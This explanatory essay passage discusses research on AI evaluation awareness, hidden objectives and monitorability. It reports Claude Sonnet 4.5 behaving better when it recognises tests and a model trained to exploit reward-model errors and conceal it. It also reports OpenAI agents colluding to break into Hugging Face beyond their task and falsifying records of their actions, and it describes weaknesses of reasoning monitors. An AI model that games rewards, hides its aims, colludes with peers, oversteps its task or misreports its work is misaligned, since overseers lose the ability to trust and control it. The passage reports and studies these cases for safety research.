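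Steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the concept. The researchers excluded garbled responses, and as a control they subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of a test by less and led to no misaligned actions. Luck may have inflated the 8% to 9% figure, because it is the highest of fourteen results, but all ten random features gave zero. The comparison is less strict for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers did not match their strengths to those of the random features.

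Two other explanations remain possible. A direction might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well, so that subtracting it removed both. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning, so that it did whatever the scenario made easy. In the deleted files case, the model wrote nothing about whether the deletion was right.

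Other scenarios suggest that recognising tests accounts for only part of the improvement. On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, it mentioned a test every time, and steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. On prompts about financial crimes, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. Zvi's commentary on the release, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also points to better results in situations the model couldn't have distinguished from real use.

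Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had met the same difficulty when working from outputs alone. It couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). The steering experiments provided an estimate of that effect, at least for one set of scenarios. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison). Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though so far with only modest effects on its behaviour.

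Anthropic could also have dealt with the problem by making its tests more realistic, which doesn't require access to activations. But test designers need to know what makes a scenario look artificial, and the features provided some evidence of this. For example, one feature that became more active on the blackmail scenarios responded to machine-generated text.

### A planted objective

Anthropic's researchers couldn't check their conclusion about Sonnet 4.5 against a known answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports the planted-flaw exercise Amodei had cited. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue an objective they had chosen, then asked other researchers to find it.

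The objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these errors and hide this. The model then also exploited errors it had only read about.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and didn't find the objective.

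A team that had noticed only the chocolate habit would have had one oddity to report. With a list of fifty such habits, it could have predicted only those fifty. Someone who knows that the model's objective is to score highly with reward models can also predict how it will respond to a description of a new error in those reward models. This is a strong reason to ask auditors to find a model's objective as well as list its faults.

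The exercise is weaker evidence for interpretability tools. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the data described the errors, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show how much access to the weights helped. The researchers had also planted a single, well-defined objective. A model that acquired its goals by accident might have several vague ones, and nobody would know the correct answer in advance.

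### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened.

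METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than by the more obvious motive of stealing the test answers. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

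Some of the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The agents could already produce the expected answer on any task, so they had little reason to steal it. Many were confident, correctly, that their tasks could not be completed in the intended way. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. Their messages and reasoning show that they hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face. The agents became less interested in the attack when it revealed nothing useful about the scorer, although many of their runs also ended at about that time.

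The agents' belief about the scorer was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included any such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Someone who knew only how the test worked would have expected them to submit those answers. To explain why hundreds of agents kept working on the problem for days, we have to mention what they believed. This is one of the clearest cases in which the concept of belief explains something about AI systems that a description of their situation leaves out.

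The motive also affects what an overseer should do. OpenAI could have protected the answers better if the agents had wanted them, but removing impossible tasks and telling agents how the scoring works would help more if they wanted to deceive the scorer. METR adds that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and tended to help their peers. That suggests a different remedy, such as stricter separation. At least one agent stayed out, and a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its reasoning that the activity was malicious and that it should avoid it.

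The word "seemed" is appropriate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. At least once, the investigators had to correct their own reading after mistaking an agent's name for that of a project phase. They had no access to the main model involved, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

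### What written reasoning is worth

METR's inference depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. Written reasoning isn't a recording of the computation behind an action, and a model could write it for an audience, though these agents seem not to have done so. They tried hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications of this kind. But they did little to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. METR suggests this assumption may have come from OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their written reasoning.

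When a model writes down a plan and then carries it out, the plan is good evidence of what it was trying to do, but an overseer learns much less from a model that writes nothing. In Anthropic's scenario with the incriminating files, the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5 never mentioned a test, yet subtracting a direction that represents being tested changed what it did. The model's recognition of the test may therefore have influenced its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

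OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, meaning that overseers could detect less from written reasoning. To illustrate why this matters, suppose that 10% of models have a certain hidden motive, and that a model without the motive appears to mention it 1% of the time.

| How often a model with the motive writes about it | Probability of the motive if it does appear in the reasoning | Probability if it doesn't |
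|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 4% |
| 20% | 69% | 8% |

In the second row, an overseer who finds nothing has little more reason to think the model is safe than she had before looking, but a written admission of misbehaviour still justifies investigating. Lower monitorability therefore weakens claims that a model is safe more than claims that it has misbehaved, and overseers who want to establish safety need other evidence.

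### Lessons from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) question whether AI researchers should describe models in such terms. They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may just have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied recordings and found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made.

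Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in some work on scheming. These researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe what a model did without comparing it with a control condition, and use words such as "scheming" that imply more about a model's mind than the results support. They also lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what evidence would count against it. For instance, a model told to pursue a goal at all costs may just be following that instruction, rather than acting on a goal of its own.

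Ren and colleagues accept the complaint about anecdotes. They cite a well-known case in which GPT-4 pretended to have impaired vision so that a worker would solve an online puzzle for it, and say such cases can't provide a reliable measure. Their benchmark measures a rate instead, with neutral questions as a control for each pressure prompt. Anthropic's experiments also had a control, the random features. AI researchers can also repeat an experiment thousands of times and alter a model's activations, neither of which was possible with Washoe.

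The motive given for the attack on Hugging Face is harder to support on these grounds. Investigators reconstructed it afterwards, without a comparison group, from a single incident, although that incident involved hundreds of agents.

The complaint about loaded words is a good reason to choose the weakest concept that fits the evidence. Anthropic's results support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many tests and behaved somewhat better because of it, but not that it was trying to fool anyone. The researchers found no increase in features related to deception or secrecy, though they admit this isn't conclusive. They suspect that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. When they reduced this recognition, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and suggestive scenarios instead of pursuing its own goals. "Evaluation awareness" describes this reasonably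 well, while "scheming" would add a claim that the experiments don't support.

Avoiding mental words altogether would also have drawbacks. The false belief about the scorer was an important part of what METR had to explain. An overseer who replaced "believed" with a neutral term would still need that term to explain the same behaviour. In their criticisms of research on scheming, Summerfield and colleagues mostly ask for better experiments, and they don't reject the research itself.

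### Testing a concept before using it

If the decision to release a model depends on a concept such as lying, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, in a way meant to remove the pressure it had been under. When evasive answers were excluded, its reports agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This second result is weaker support than it looks, because a model that rereads its answer can recognise a falsehood without having any record of what it had intended.

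In a more independent check, the researchers had models choose between outcomes that included honest and dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that preferred the honest outcomes more strongly also lied less on the benchmark. Lie detectors could provide another measure, and EleutherAI, a research group, describes a competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams built them. But if researchers train a detector on examples labelled by the benchmark's rules, its agreement with the benchmark gives the benchmark little independent support.

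Even a single measure can vary with the strictness of its criteria. METR's investigators estimated that at least 20% of the agents in their data had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, were around 50%. A regulator with a 30% limit would pass or fail the same agents depending on the evaluators' definition.

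A useful concept should also predict cases that played no part in defining it. The planted objective predicted that the model would exploit errors it had only read about, and Smolin and Wilder's estimates of belief held up across subjects. Evaluation awareness has done less well. Anthropic's researchers ran an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 1,000 times on the invented scenarios. In the runs where the model didn't mention a test, the activity of four features related to fakery and fiction predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Recognition of tests can therefore affect the overall rate of misbehaviour without explaining much about why the model misbehaves in some runs and not others.

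The last test is whether behaviour changes as expected when researchers intervene on what the concept refers to. Ren and colleagues found that instructing two Llama 2 models to be honest improved their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Training the models' internal representations to be more like those produced by honest prompts improved the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Honesty scores rose as expected, but both models still lied often. The score counts evasion as honesty, so a careful evaluator would also check whether the models had merely become more evasive.

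Nobody has run such a test for the motive that METR inferred. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. If METR is right, those agents should submit the answers they have and stop trying to learn about the scorer. If they kept trying, the false belief would not have been the main reason for the attack.
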